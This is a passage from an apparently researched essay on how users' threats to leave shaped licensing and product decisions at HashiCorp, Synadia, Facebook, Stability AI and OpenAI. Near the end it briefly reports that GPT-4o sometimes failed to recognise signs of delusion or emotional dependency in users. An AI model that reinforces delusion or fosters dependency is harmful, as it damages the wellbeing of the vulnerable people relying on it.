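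The chief executive, Dave McJannet, gave a fuller answer at the company's user conference in October. He said that the largest customers had reacted well and that many wished HashiCorp had acted sooner, according to The Stack's *HashiCorp CEO predicts OSS-free Silicon Valley unless the open source model evolves*. He had offered to keep working with the four companies most affected if they paid part of the research and development costs, but they declined. McJannet called the Linux Foundation's decision to house the fork "tragic for open source innovation".

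### Why the threat failed

OpenTofu's threat was credible, but it came after the decision, and the people who made it could do HashiCorp little harm by leaving.

The manifesto complains of "little or no advance notice", but McJannet said that HashiCorp had discussed the change with the major cloud vendors before announcing it. If so, the company had consulted the firms best able to build a rival Terraform and surprised everyone else. Open Source Watch (2023) noted that no major cloud provider joined the fork at its start. Cloud companies earn money when Terraform sets up servers on their platforms, and the BSL did not interfere with that. By contrast, AWS had forked Elasticsearch, and would later back Valkey, to protect services it was already selling.

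HashiCorp also had almost no outside programmers to lose. Foster found that in the year before the change, 21 employees who had each made at least five commits wrote 93% of the lines added to Terraform. Only two outsiders made that many commits, and together they added 84 lines. In the year after, two outsiders again made at least five commits, and together they added 353 lines.

OpenTofu therefore had to start with people who were new to the code. None of the 31 people who made at least five commits in its first year had contributed to Terraform before. The three companies that had promised to pay engineers wrote about four fifths of the new lines. Spacelift's ten engineers wrote 55%, env0's six wrote 17% and Scalr's three wrote 8%. More than 100 companies had signed the manifesto, but regular contributors came from only 11 organisations.

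Foster counted only the main Terraform repository, which leaves out the many modules and plugins that outsiders wrote and that make the program useful. HashiCorp put little of that work at risk. It kept almost all its libraries and developer kits under the MPL, and because OpenTofu stayed compatible with Terraform, someone who wrote a module for one could usually offer it to users of the other.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on contributors, is that HashiCorp expected to lose only firms that paid it nothing. Dadgar and McJannet both described the change in these terms, and the sales figures are consistent with their account. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that HashiCorp had 897 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in January 2024, up from 798 a year earlier. Those customers supplied 89% of its revenue, so HashiCorp would have lost 11% if every smaller customer had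 left for OpenTofu.

Later results looked worse. In the quarter to July 2024, HashiCorp (2024) reported revenue growth of 15%. Its net dollar retention, which compares what existing customers spend with what they spent a year earlier, had fallen from 124% to 110%. The fork was not clearly to blame, because growth had slowed before OpenTofu released anything. On the August 2023 earnings call, an analyst noted that HashiCorp had been growing at 52% a year earlier and was now forecasting 14%. McJannet attributed this mainly to customers who were watching their budgets and starting with smaller purchases.

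The explanation based on payment seems stronger. Foster's figures alone don't account for HashiCorp's confidence, because a company with no outside contributors could still fear losing customers. If only competitors were sure to leave, HashiCorp had no reason to stop them. It would have had more to fear if several dozen of its largest customers had threatened to cancel their contracts, but they could keep using Terraform exactly as before and had little reason to threaten that. Even users who disliked the change were slow to move. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that HashiCorp had lost some of its sparkle for her, but her organisation was still hesitant to deploy the fork.

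HashiCorp may still have underestimated the long-term loss. The OpenTF Manifesto predicted that developers choosing what to learn, and companies choosing what to buy, would increasingly pick open alternatives. Such damage builds up over years, so it does not appear in the next quarter's sales.

### Terraform under IBM

In April 2024 HashiCorp accused OpenTofu of copying code that HashiCorp had released under the BSL. OpenTofu "vehemently denied" this, according to ITPro's *HashiCorp's claims of code theft dubbed "embarrassing" episode*, and said the disputed code came from files HashiCorp had published under the MPL before the fork. Such an accusation can deter a cautious company from using a fork even if it never reaches court.

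Later that month HashiCorp agreed to sell itself to IBM. It told shareholders that the price was $35 a share, which valued the company at $6.4 billion. IBM completed the purchase on 27 February 2025 (cloudmagazin, 2026). Edge had warned of such a change of ownership. If HashiCorp had promised a permanently open licence, as the manifesto demanded, that promise would have passed within two years to a company that had never made it. If Terraform now loses customers over the licence, IBM bears the loss, because HashiCorp's former shareholders have already been paid.

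IBM has kept the BSL. In June 2026, almost three years after the ultimatum, *OpenTofu vs Terraform* (Chizhik, 2026) still listed licensing among the main differences between the two tools. IBM is also still investing in Terraform. In October 2026, *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era* (Chen, 2026) announced a built-in system for writing and enforcing rules about infrastructure, part of an effort to let AI agents manage it safely.

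OpenTofu has survived as well. According to CNCF's *OpenTofu*, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that looks after widely used cloud software, accepted it in April 2025 at the Sandbox level for early-stage projects. Version 1.12, released in May 2026, lets a team use one configuration to protect its live systems from accidental deletion while leaving test systems unprotected. InfoQ's *OpenTofu 1.12* (2026) traces requests for this feature to 2016 and says HashiCorp never shipped it.

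The number of people who have switched is hard to estimate. cloudmagazin reports 9.8 million downloads of OpenTofu and cites a survey from late 2024 in which 38% of Terraform users were evaluating the fork or migrating to it. These figures have the same weaknesses as Valkey's, and Spacelift ran the survey. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) uses GitHub stars and copies as a rough proxy for usage and concludes that relicensed projects lost some users to their forks, and lost more where a foundation ran the fork.

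Bovenizer (2025) reported in *Fidelity's open source drive sees Terraform ditched for OpenTofu* that the financial company Fidelity was leaving Terraform. According to cloudmagazin, it moved more than 50,000 state files (Terraform's records of what it has built), covering over four million resources. Matt Gowie, who runs the consultancy Masterpoint, told TechTarget that all but one of the firm's roughly eight client projects that year used OpenTofu, because he objected to the licence. The BSL does not restrict internal use, so neither Fidelity nor Masterpoint's clients needed to leave. Dadgar had counted users like these among the 99% whom the change would not affect. These cases are too few to show that he was wrong about the business, but they show that some people will go to the trouble of moving because of a restriction that does not apply to them.

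### MongoDB and the fork that never came

The company MongoDB had published its database, also called MongoDB, under the AGPL. In October 2018, a year after going public, it moved the database to a license of its own, the SSPL. In a 2026 presentation, Foster credits MongoDB with starting the recent wave of relicensing and notes that its change did not lead to a fork.

MongoDB's old licence, the AGPL, probably explains part of this. OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey all began from code that a company could combine with its own closed software. A fork of MongoDB would have had to stay under the AGPL, which some large firms ban, and a cloud company that paid engineers to maintain it would have had to share its changes with every competitor. The AGPL may have weakened the threat of a fork in this case.

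Ordinary users had little to complain about either, since a business that ran MongoDB for its own website could carry on as before. The cloud companies were therefore the natural ones to lead the opposition, but they had another option.

In January 2019, three months after the licence change, Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database service that accepts many of the same commands as MongoDB, so programs written for MongoDB can often run on it with few changes. FerretDB, an open source project that began in 2021, does something similar by translating MongoDB commands for PostgreSQL, an open source database. Building such a substitute is a form of exit that requires no right to the original code, because the developers write their own code to reproduce how the program behaves. No change to MongoDB's copyright licence can therefore cut them off from the work they have already done.

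Compatible substitutes are hard to build, however. A fork starts with every feature of the original, while the makers of a substitute have to reproduce those features and keep up as the original changes. Customers who rely on a feature the substitute lacks cannot move. DocumentDB may hold down MongoDB's prices by competing for its customers, but it doesn't restore an open licence or give volunteers a common project to join. Once Amazon had its own product, it had even less reason to pay for an openly licensed fork.

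### Did the vendors gain from relicensing?

MongoDB and HashiCorp both kept their restrictive licences. In RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), Rachel Stephens examined whether companies profit from such licences. She found four companies that had left open source and published their accounts. For each, she charted revenue, net income and market capitalisation (the total value of a company's shares), and marked the date of the licence change.

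| Company | Joined the stock market | Changed its licence | Market value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2017 | October 2018 | Grew enormously |
| Elastic | October 2018 | Early 2021 | Grew moderately |
| HashiCorp | December 2021 | August 2023 | Fell |
| Confluent | June 2021 | December 2018 (parts of its platform) | No earlier value to compare |

Revenue kept growing at about the same rate after the licence changes. Market values went in different directions, and none of the companies had yet made a profit. Stephens saw no clear link between giving up an open source licence and becoming more valuable. She disclosed that Elastic, HashiCorp and MongoDB were RedMonk clients, but her finding hardly favours them.

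The sample is only four companies, and the data for three of them are limited. Confluent was private when it changed its licence, so its results before and after the change can't be compared. MongoDB had been public for only a year before its change, and HashiCorp had only a year of results after its own. Stephens adds that other business decisions and the stock market affect all these figures, and that nobody can know how the companies would have done under their old licences.

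The missing comparison matters most, because vendors tend to relicense when they are worried about growth. If relicensing kept a company's sales rising at the old rate when they would otherwise have slowed, it succeeded, but Stephens's charts would show no change in growth. Her data do make it unlikely that relicensing regularly brings a large, rapid jump in revenue, but they would not reveal a small benefit or one that takes many years to arrive.

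The charts are equally unhelpful for judging how much a fork harms the original vendor. MongoDB, which had no fork, gained far more value than Elastic and HashiCorp, whose software was forked. This fits the idea that forks hurt vendors, but with only one company without a fork in the comparison, the difference could easily be chance.

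## NATS and React: threats that changed the owner's decision

Synadia and Facebook backed down before their users had settled on an alternative, whereas HashiCorp, Elastic and Redis had all changed their licences before anyone forked their software. Synadia had given its messaging software, NATS, to a neutral foundation and then tried to take it back. Facebook had broken no pledge, but it removed an unwelcome term from React's licence. Its retreat shows that people who can leave may get a company to change its terms, which is only indirect evidence that they can make it keep a promise.

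### Synadia asks for its project back

NATS carries messages between the parts of a large computer system, such as from a shop's website to its warehouse. Derek Collison created it around 2010, and The Stack's *We want it back* lists AT&T, Walmart and Volvo among its users. Collison founded Synadia in 2017 to build a business on NATS. In March 2018 the project joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that later accepted OpenTofu.

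A company that donates a project to CNCF can no longer relicense it on its own. CNCF's charter also requires the company to hand over the project's trademarks, which are the legal rights to its name and logo. According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), Synadia's chief executive, Collison, promised in writing to hand over the NATS trademarks.

By 2025 Synadia thought it had made a bad bargain. Collison (2025) estimated in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io* that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97% of contributions to the NATS server. The most active contributor not paid by either company ranked 22nd. Collison told the podcast The Changelog that some of America's 50 largest companies ran critical services on NATS but refused on principle to pay for established CNCF projects. CNCF had also declined in 2020 to promote NATS to its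 top level because too much of the server code came from one company.

Collison began talks about leaving in February 2025. heise online's *Is a split imminent?* reports that Synadia's lawyer demanded the project's internet domain and GitHub repositories on 27 March, with a deadline of 10 April, and that Collison submitted a proposal to leave on 9 April. Under the proposal, the server would move to the Business Source License (BSL), which HashiCorp had chosen for Terraform.

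Collison has since said that leaving CNCF and relicensing the server were separate questions. He said Synadia was only considering the BSL for a fork of the server, and that an open version would have continued alongside it. The proposal, as CNCF quotes it, was more definite: "Upon leaving CNCF, Synadia will adopt" the BSL for the server.

### Who held what

| Asset | Holder in April 2025 | What Synadia wanted | After the settlement |
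|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Anyone, under Apache 2.0 | BSL for future server versions | Apache 2.0 continues |
| Registered trademarks in the name and logo | Synadia | To keep them | Linux Foundation |
| The nats.io domain | CNCF | Its return | CNCF |
| GitHub repositories | CNCF | Sole control | CNCF |

Synadia still held the trademarks because of a dispute with Major League Baseball, which had objected that "NATS" conflicted with the nickname of the Washington Nationals. CNCF says it paid for lawyers to help, then told Synadia it could either rename the open source project or win the dispute and hand over the marks. Synadia chose to fight and won. It then accepted $10,000 from CNCF towards its legal expenses but never transferred the marks.

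Collison remembers the episode differently. He told The Changelog that CNCF had been unwilling to defend the name and had offered him a keynote slot at its conference if he changed it. Synadia, then a year-old start-up, defended the name mostly with its own money, and he resented being told afterwards to hand the name over. He had also believed that a company had to transfer its trademarks only once CNCF promoted a project to the top level, but he admitted to Runtime that this was wrong (*Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute*).

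CNCF seems not to have noticed the gap for five years. Its chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, told Runtime that CNCF had over 200 projects and assumed members would follow rules they had signed. When he reported the outcome to the governing board in June 2025, a board member asked when CNCF would finish auditing its current projects, according to the minutes (CNCF, 2025).

### From the lawyer's letter to the settlement

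CNCF refused the demands. On 23 April the Linux Foundation asked the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel Synadia's registrations, and the next day CNCF made the dispute public. It said it would keep hosting NATS under Apache 2.0 as long as people were interested, and it appealed for new maintainers. Synadia could stop contributing, or fork the code and sell a closed product under another name.

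Collison's resistance lasted less than a week. On 29 April he told Runtime that Synadia intended to give up the trademark because "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness is not worth it". On 1 May, CNCF (2025) and Synadia announced a settlement that assigned both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation. Synadia agreed to go on maintaining NATS and kept the right to make a closed fork under a new name.

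On 13 May Synadia gave up that plan too. Collison (2025) wrote in *Synadia and the NATS project* that the company had received a "tremendous amount of feedback" from customers, partners and others, and that NATS would continue under Apache 2.0 with Synadia's support. The project has kept its name and its home since then. Van Veen, Twigg and Sciascia (2026) announced a new version in *NATS Server 2.14 Release* on 30 April 2026, almost exactly a year after the settlement.

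### Why the name decided it

An open source licence usually gives no right to the project's name, so the forks of Redis, Elasticsearch and Terraform had to take new names and persuade users to follow. Each owner kept the name, the website and the repositories from which people downloaded updates, so users who did nothing stayed with the owner.

Because CNCF controlled these assets, Synadia would have had to start a fork, choose a name and ask users to move to get the new licence it wanted. Users who did nothing would have stayed with the open version. The difficulty of coordinating a move, which usually protects a company from its critics, would therefore have worked against Synadia.

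The trademark was the weak point in CNCF's position. As long as Synadia owned it, the company could hope to sell BSL software called NATS and dispute CNCF's right to use the name. Runtime pointed out that once Synadia accepted its duty to transfer the mark, it could no longer call any relicensed code NATS. Collison could have forked the code at any time, but he was not willing to lose the name. He told Runtime that he had put his "heart, sweat and tears" into it for 15 years.

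CNCF could legally have continued NATS without Synadia, because it had an irrevocable licence to the code and controlled the domain and repositories. It could also point to Cortex, a CNCF project that others kept going after the company Grafana left it in 2022 and forked it as Mimir. Collison considers Cortex less of a success than CNCF does and says that Amazon now provides most of its support.

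Finding programmers would have been harder. CNCF said more than 700 organisations besides Synadia had contributed to NATS. That count covers the whole project, while the 97% figure covers money for the server, the central part of NATS. Collison said a new engineer had needed eight months to a year to work confidently anywhere in the server's code, even while being paid and personally taught by its main authors. heise online argued that if he had moved his developers to a fork, little of the original would have been left in the long run.

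That may be too pessimistic. OpenTofu survived without Terraform's programmers because three companies paid for new ones. NATS had users large enough to do the same, though none had publicly promised to. CNCF probably could have kept the existing software secure and working, but matching Synadia's pace of development would have taken much longer.

CNCF's threat was credible under the three-part test for whether a threat of exit protects a pledge, because CNCF and the users only had to stay where they were. The threat also reached Synadia in time. Unlike HashiCorp, Synadia needed someone else to act, so it had to ask CNCF to hand over the domain and repositories and then wait.

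Whether Synadia stood to lose more than it could gain is less certain. It hoped to earn money from large companies that paid nothing, but it has never published an estimate of how much. It risked losing its name, the trust of its existing customers and perhaps a court case. Runtime thought Synadia had already damaged its credibility with customers and gained little.

A simpler explanation is that Synadia gave way because it expected to lose in court. It had made a written promise and taken money connected with the trademark, and a court might have rejected its lawyer's claim that CNCF's rules were too vague to enforce. If that was the reason, the law made its pledge binding and the users' loyalties hardly mattered. Collison told The Changelog that he had probably already decided to concede if CNCF held firm, even if his lawyers thought Synadia might win. He has an obvious reason to present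 a concession forced by a weak case as a generous choice. But if he is right, the lawyer's letter was a bluff, and Synadia dropped it when CNCF resisted.

The legal dispute explains Synadia's concession on 1 May better than its concession on 13 May. The settlement left Synadia free to release a BSL fork under a new name, but Synadia dropped the idea on 13 May after hearing from customers and partners. Losing the name had made the fork less attractive, so the dispute still contributed, but the second concession looks more like a response to people whose business Synadia needed.

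Users may have lost some future open-source code when Synadia dropped its BSL plan. Under that plan, each new server version would have become fully open after two years. Synadia now sells separate commercial products that work with the open server, and it has no obligation ever to open them. Collison argued that the BSL would have been the stronger commitment to open source. He may be right about the code, but the plan required users to trust a company that had just tried to withdraw from an earlier commitment.

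### React's patent clause

React is a library of ready-made code for building the parts of a web page that people click on and type into. Facebook released it under a permissive BSD licence, which allowed people to copy the code. It also added a patent grant, which assured them that Facebook would not sue them over any Facebook patents that covered React.

Facebook made the patent grant conditional: anyone who brought a patent claim against Facebook, on any subject, would lose the grant. Suppose a camera maker uses React on its website and sues Facebook for copying a patented lens. The lawsuit would end the camera maker's patent rights in React. It could still use the code under the BSD licence, as RedMonk's *Facebook's About Face* explains, but without protection from any patent Facebook might hold on it. Under the Apache licence, the camera maker would lose its patent rights in a program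 only if it claimed that the program itself infringed a patent.

On 15 July 2017 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open source projects, barred them from using code under this licence. Apache gave projects that already relied on such code until 31 August to replace it and allowed no exceptions, according to the notice preserved in the Apache mailing list's *Facebook BSD+patents license and Apache products* (2017). Apache wants anyone to be able to reuse its software without accepting extra conditions. It objected that the clause passed later users a risk "imbalanced in favor of the licensor" (InfoQ, 2017).

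Facebook relicensed RocksDB, a storage engine used by several Apache projects, almost at once, as WP Tavern's *React Users Petition Facebook to Re-license React.js* reported. But on 18 August it refused to relicense React. Facebook said in *Explaining React's license* that its success had made it a target for baseless patent suits and that the clause reduced the cost of fighting them. It apologised to teams that might have to rewrite their software and accepted that it "may lose some React community members".

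### WordPress leaves, briefly

The next objection came from WordPress, a free program for running websites. Its co-founder Matt Mullenweg had drafted a long announcement that WordPress was officially adopting React, but in mid-September he wrote on his blog, ma.tt (2017), that he would not publish it. The team building Gutenberg, WordPress's new editor, would rewrite it with another library, delaying the editor by at least several weeks. Mullenweg's company, Automattic, would then rewrite its own large React project to match.

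Automattic's lawyers saw no problem with the clause for the company itself. But Mullenweg worried that WordPress updates went to more than a quarter of all websites, whose owners would inherit a clause that many found confusing and threatening. He did not think WordPress should have to persuade them it was harmless. Apache had objected for a similar reason. Both distributed software to other people, so even a small or doubtful legal risk could make them leave.

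About a week later, on 22 September, Facebook announced that React and three related projects, Jest, Flow and Immutable.js, would move to the MIT licence, a short and very common permissive licence with no patent clause. In *Relicensing React, Jest, Flow, and Immutable.js*, Facebook conceded that many teams had gone through the process of choosing an alternative and that it did not expect to win them back. Mullenweg welcomed the decision and said that WordPress could now officially support React.

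These departures were credible because other libraries did the same job as React. Mullenweg named Preact, Polymer and Vue. In July, volunteers who build software for librarians discussed React on the Koha mailing list (2017). One developer there said Preact appeared to be "drop-in compatible" apart from a few small differences, and suggested starting with it and switching to React if Facebook settled the licence question. A fork of React would not have solved the problem, since only Facebook could grant rights under its own patents.

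These substitutes offered less patent protection than React did. A patent can cover a method no matter who writes the code, so if Facebook had patented the ideas behind React, Preact's users might also have needed a licence, which Facebook had not given them. RedMonk noted a related weakness in the MIT licence, which contains no explicit patent grant and so left React's users with an untested, implied one. Most users seem to have disliked Facebook's unusual condition more than they valued the protection that came with it.

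### What Facebook stood to lose

Facebook knew in August that some users would leave and decided that it could accept losing them. WordPress's threat to leave made the expected loss much larger. Developers of tens of thousands of WordPress plugins (add-ons that extend a site) had reason to use whatever library WordPress chose, so many of them would have left with it. Mullenweg had publicly committed to an expensive rewrite, which made the threat more believable than a petition. He announced the rewrite before work on it began, while Facebook could still prevent it.

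The departures also threatened the legal protection that the clause gave Facebook. RedMonk observed that a popular library with such a clause could discourage hundreds or thousands of organisations from suing Facebook over anything. An organisation that had replaced React would no longer have that reason not to sue.

Observers disagree about how much the protection was ever worth. The lawyer Meeker (2017), in *Don't Over-REACT to the Facebook Patents License*, called the controversy more partisan than practical. A commentator quoted by InfoQ searched quickly and found no Facebook patents that covered React. If none existed, losing the patent grant would not have harmed a user, and the clause would hardly have discouraged anyone from suing. RedMonk was not convinced that the clause was harmless, because Facebook gave it up only after so much pressure.

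Facebook's other choices suggest that the clause had some value to the company, though probably not much. When Facebook gave way on React, it could have kept a narrower form of protection by adopting the Apache licence, but it chose to have none. Yet it kept the clause on many other popular projects for the time being. This may be because few people were threatening to leave those projects, which would fit the three-part test, but Facebook also said that each project needed its own review.

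The timing suggests that WordPress was decisive but doesn't prove it. Facebook had resisted Apache for weeks, then gave way within about a week of Mullenweg's post. But a major new version, React 16, was due the following week, and a release is a natural time to change a licence. Facebook did not mention WordPress in its announcement. It described several weeks of disappointment among users and many teams looking for alternatives, so WordPress may have settled a decision that Facebook was already reconsidering.

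Facebook gave up little by dropping the clause, so its retreat is weak evidence about whether threats can make companies keep expensive pledges. A threat that persuades a company to drop a clause of doubtful value might not persuade it to forgo a large new source of income.

Meta, formerly Facebook, has given up ownership of React. Carroll (2026), in *The React Foundation*, announced on 24 February 2026 that React belongs to an independent foundation under the Linux Foundation, with Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among its eight founding members. According to Expo's *The React Foundation*, the new body manages React's repositories and trademarks, the same kinds of assets Synadia had fought over in NATS. To put a patent clause in React again, Meta would have to persuade the foundation or start a fork under another name.

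## Stable Diffusion 3, GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5: quick concessions to users

AI developers have sometimes conceded to their users faster than Facebook did over React. In 2024 Stability AI rewrote an unpopular licence 23 days after issuing it. In 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and agreed a day later to restore it. In 2026 Anthropic changed a hidden restriction within about two days of disclosing it. None of the three had clearly broken a public pledge. Their users were defending something they had come to expect, and the companies made their pledges afterwards, as part of the concessions.

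### Civitai refuses Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that turn written descriptions into pictures. Stability AI has published their weights since 2022, and the models run on graphics cards that hobbyists can afford. Many people fine-tune them, which means training them further on chosen images to draw a particular style or person. Civitai, a popular website for sharing these fine-tuned models, also runs its own image generator.

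Stability released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024. Anyone could still download the weights, but the licence was stricter. Non-commercial use was free, while artists and small firms that made money from their images needed a paid creator licence. This was available only to businesses with revenue below $1 million and capped them at 6,000 images a month. The model also disappointed users, who flooded a Reddit forum with pictures it had made of mangled hands and distorted bodies, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*.

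On 17 June Civitai banned the new model and any model trained on its output. Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, thought the licence gave Stability too much power over other people's work. Stability was in financial trouble and had lost its chief executive in March, so somebody else might soon own its rights. Maier imagined a new owner who "comes to collect" a year later, forcing people to take down their models or pay large fees. Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement* reports that on 27 June Civitai published emails from Stability indicating that anyone who downloaded a fine-tuned version would also need Stability's permission. Civitai kept the ban.

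Civitai had little to lose by leaving, because its users already had Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, older models with more permissive licences, and many of them thought the new model was worse. Like the users of NATS, they only had to keep using what they had. Stability had more to lose, because hobbyists had always improved its models for free and the new model needed that work.

Civitai also helped start a longer-term alternative. In late June, it joined the image-generation company Invoke and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running such models, in announcing the Open Model Initiative, which would develop openly licensed models. The announcement showed that three important partners were willing to act together, but 404 Media found that the initiative was still mostly a chat server, and it had no new model for users to move to.

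Stability AI relaxed its license on 5 July, 18 days after the ban. Its *License Update* acknowledged "confusion and concern" about the old terms and made the model free for anyone with annual revenue below $1 million, with no cap on the number of images. Civitai lifted its ban and later added the model to its generator.

The ban probably mattered, since it came before the new terms and they dealt with several of the complaints about the licence. But Stability had also just found new investors and a new chief executive, who might have reconsidered the licence anyway. The creator licence was too new to have earned much from this model, so G, the gain from keeping the strict terms, was probably small.

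### The promise about deletion

In its announcement, Stability also addressed Maier's fear that someone would one day force people to take their models down. The company promised to "never ask you to delete" pictures, fine-tuned models or anything else made with its models, whether or not the user had paid. The promise held only if the new licence applied to the user, and the user did not use the model for anything illegal or "clearly violate" the licence or Stability's acceptable use policy, a separate list of forbidden uses.

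The licence itself gave users much less protection. The text that Stability AI (2024) issued the same day let the company end the agreement over any breach, clear or not, and the user then had to delete the model and everything derived from it. The licence also ended automatically when a business passed $1 million in revenue. A small firm that built its product on a fine-tuned model and grew past that limit would need a new licence, which Stability could refuse. The promise did not help such a firm, because the community licence no longer applied to it.

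Users gained ownership of the models they derived. But the licence still counted a model trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion as a derivative of Stable Diffusion, and so subject to the same rules. Maier had objected to Stability's power over such models. The licence also required users to follow the acceptable use policy "as may be updated from time to time", so Stability could change what its promise covered without changing the promise's wording.

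Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 31 July 2025, prohibits "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence", even for people who run the weights on their own computers. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) described the ban on sexually explicit images as a new restriction and said the site had to act at once to comply. Civitai withdrew Stability's newer models from its generator, along with 563 fine-tuned models and other derivatives, and removed fewer than 6,000 images with adult ratings. Uploaders had seven days to download their images, and everyone could still download the 563 derivatives.

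Stability kept the literal terms of its promise. The new policy contains no instruction to delete anything, Civitai took the images down, and Stability had promised nothing to people who violated the policy. But the promise was weak protection, because Stability could change the policy and so change who was covered. Someone who had fine-tuned a model to draw erotic scenes in 2024, relying on the word "never", could keep the file after July 2025 only if they stopped using it for that purpose. If they continued, Stability could end their licence and require them to delete the file.

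Civitai did not repeat its 2024 ban. It promised to "advocate for creative freedom", but it had little reason to fight, because the affected derivatives had "historically seen very limited use". Refusing to host Stability's models would no longer have hurt Stability much. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how Civitai and a rival, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic models under pressure from payment companies. A site that defended explicit images risked losing its ability to take payments.

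The new policy did not cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and Civitai kept hosting explicit images made with them. Users of these models were protected by the older licences they already had, not by the 2024 promise.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT and comes back

GPT-4o users had no model files to fall back on, because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. Until August 2025, most people who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, talked to GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-5, on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from the consumer version. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) points out that there was no notice period. Software developers could still use the old models through the API, the paid connection for other programs.

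OpenAI does not seem to have promised publicly that it would keep GPT-4o. One user wrote in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* that customer support had confirmed in writing on 22 June that no existing model would be removed when GPT-5 launched. If so, a support agent had made one customer a promise that the company did not keep. Most people had assumed that a product they paid for would not be removed suddenly.

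Users objected to losing GPT-4o for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign to save the model. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. Some of these users had spent a long time learning its quirks and developing prompts that suited it. About 27% described a personal attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, and 6% expressed both. Both groups could cancel and subscribe to a rival chatbot, but no rival offered GPT-4o. The closest substitute was a third-party service that used OpenAI's API.

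On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users had it back. Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again.

*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the decision to users cancelling. Some users did say they would cancel. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said, "I'm done." OpenAI gave no count of cancellations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) that usage had risen since GPT-5 came out. Usage could have risen even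 if subscribers left, because many free users may have been trying the new model.

OpenAI restored the model only to paying users, which suggests that it cared about losing their money. But it also had a simpler reason to leave free users out, which was to keep the list of models short for most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Turley said that the removal was never about cost and that OpenAI wanted to spare ordinary users a confusing list.

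### Fifteen days' notice

The concession began to shrink within weeks. According to the #keep4o movement's own history, *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), users discovered in late September 2025 that ChatGPT was passing some GPT-4o conversations to a different model without telling them. Turley confirmed it and described it as a way to strengthen safeguards. The campaign says that on 29 October Altman promised adults the older models without this rerouting and said there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. About a month later, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version meant to match the model in ChatGPT. This sequence led one developer, quoted in *Sam Altman to host AI town hall, asks builders to submit questions*, to ask how anyone could trust a roadmap that changed so fast.

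On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said it had restored the model partly because users needed more time to move their work, and that the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had warmer, more adjustable personalities. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

Altman never said how many days "plenty of notice" meant, so it is debatable whether 15 days qualifies. Turley made a more checkable promise when he told Heath that users would get a warning "just like we do in the API". By the campaign's dates, developers who used chatgpt-4o-latest had 80 days' notice of its removal, while ChatGPT subscribers had 15. Platformer had argued in August that people deserved at least several months. OpenAI kept part of the pledge by giving notice, but the notice was short by Turley's own standard.

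Campaigners threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" on 13 February unless OpenAI met their demands by the night before. They wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, apologise, and publish the model's weights, which would have let users run a copy that OpenAI could not switch off. The threat was meant as a deterrent, and it was credible because GPT-4o's most devoted users would have less reason to keep paying once the model was gone.

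OpenAI went ahead anyway, partly because a company with hundreds of millions of users could afford to lose the subscribers who might leave. The campaign complained that OpenAI had calculated the 0.1% by dividing the number of GPT-4o users by about 800 million people, most of whom used ChatGPT for free and could not select the model. That is a fair criticism of the percentage, but OpenAI's possible loss depends on the number of people. If the total was 800 million, 0.1% would be 800,000 daily users, nearly all of them paying. If every one had a $20 plan and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $16 million a month. Some paid more, and people who used GPT-4o less often might have left too, but many would surely have stayed.

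Altman's decision to judge the model by its usage also weakened the protest. Anyone who cancelled in August, or gave up on GPT-4o when the rerouting began, was no longer counted among its users in January. Their departure made the retirement easier to justify, much as the school in Hirschman's example no longer had to face its most critical parents once they had left.

OpenAI also had a safety reason to retire GPT-4o. Days before it first removed the model, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. So for some people, the attachment that made them want to keep the model was part of the problem. The campaign rejected this as a slur on users, many of them disabled, who said the model helped them cope with daily life. Its evidence came from its own survey of 604 people, who were presumably more attached to GPT-4o than most users.

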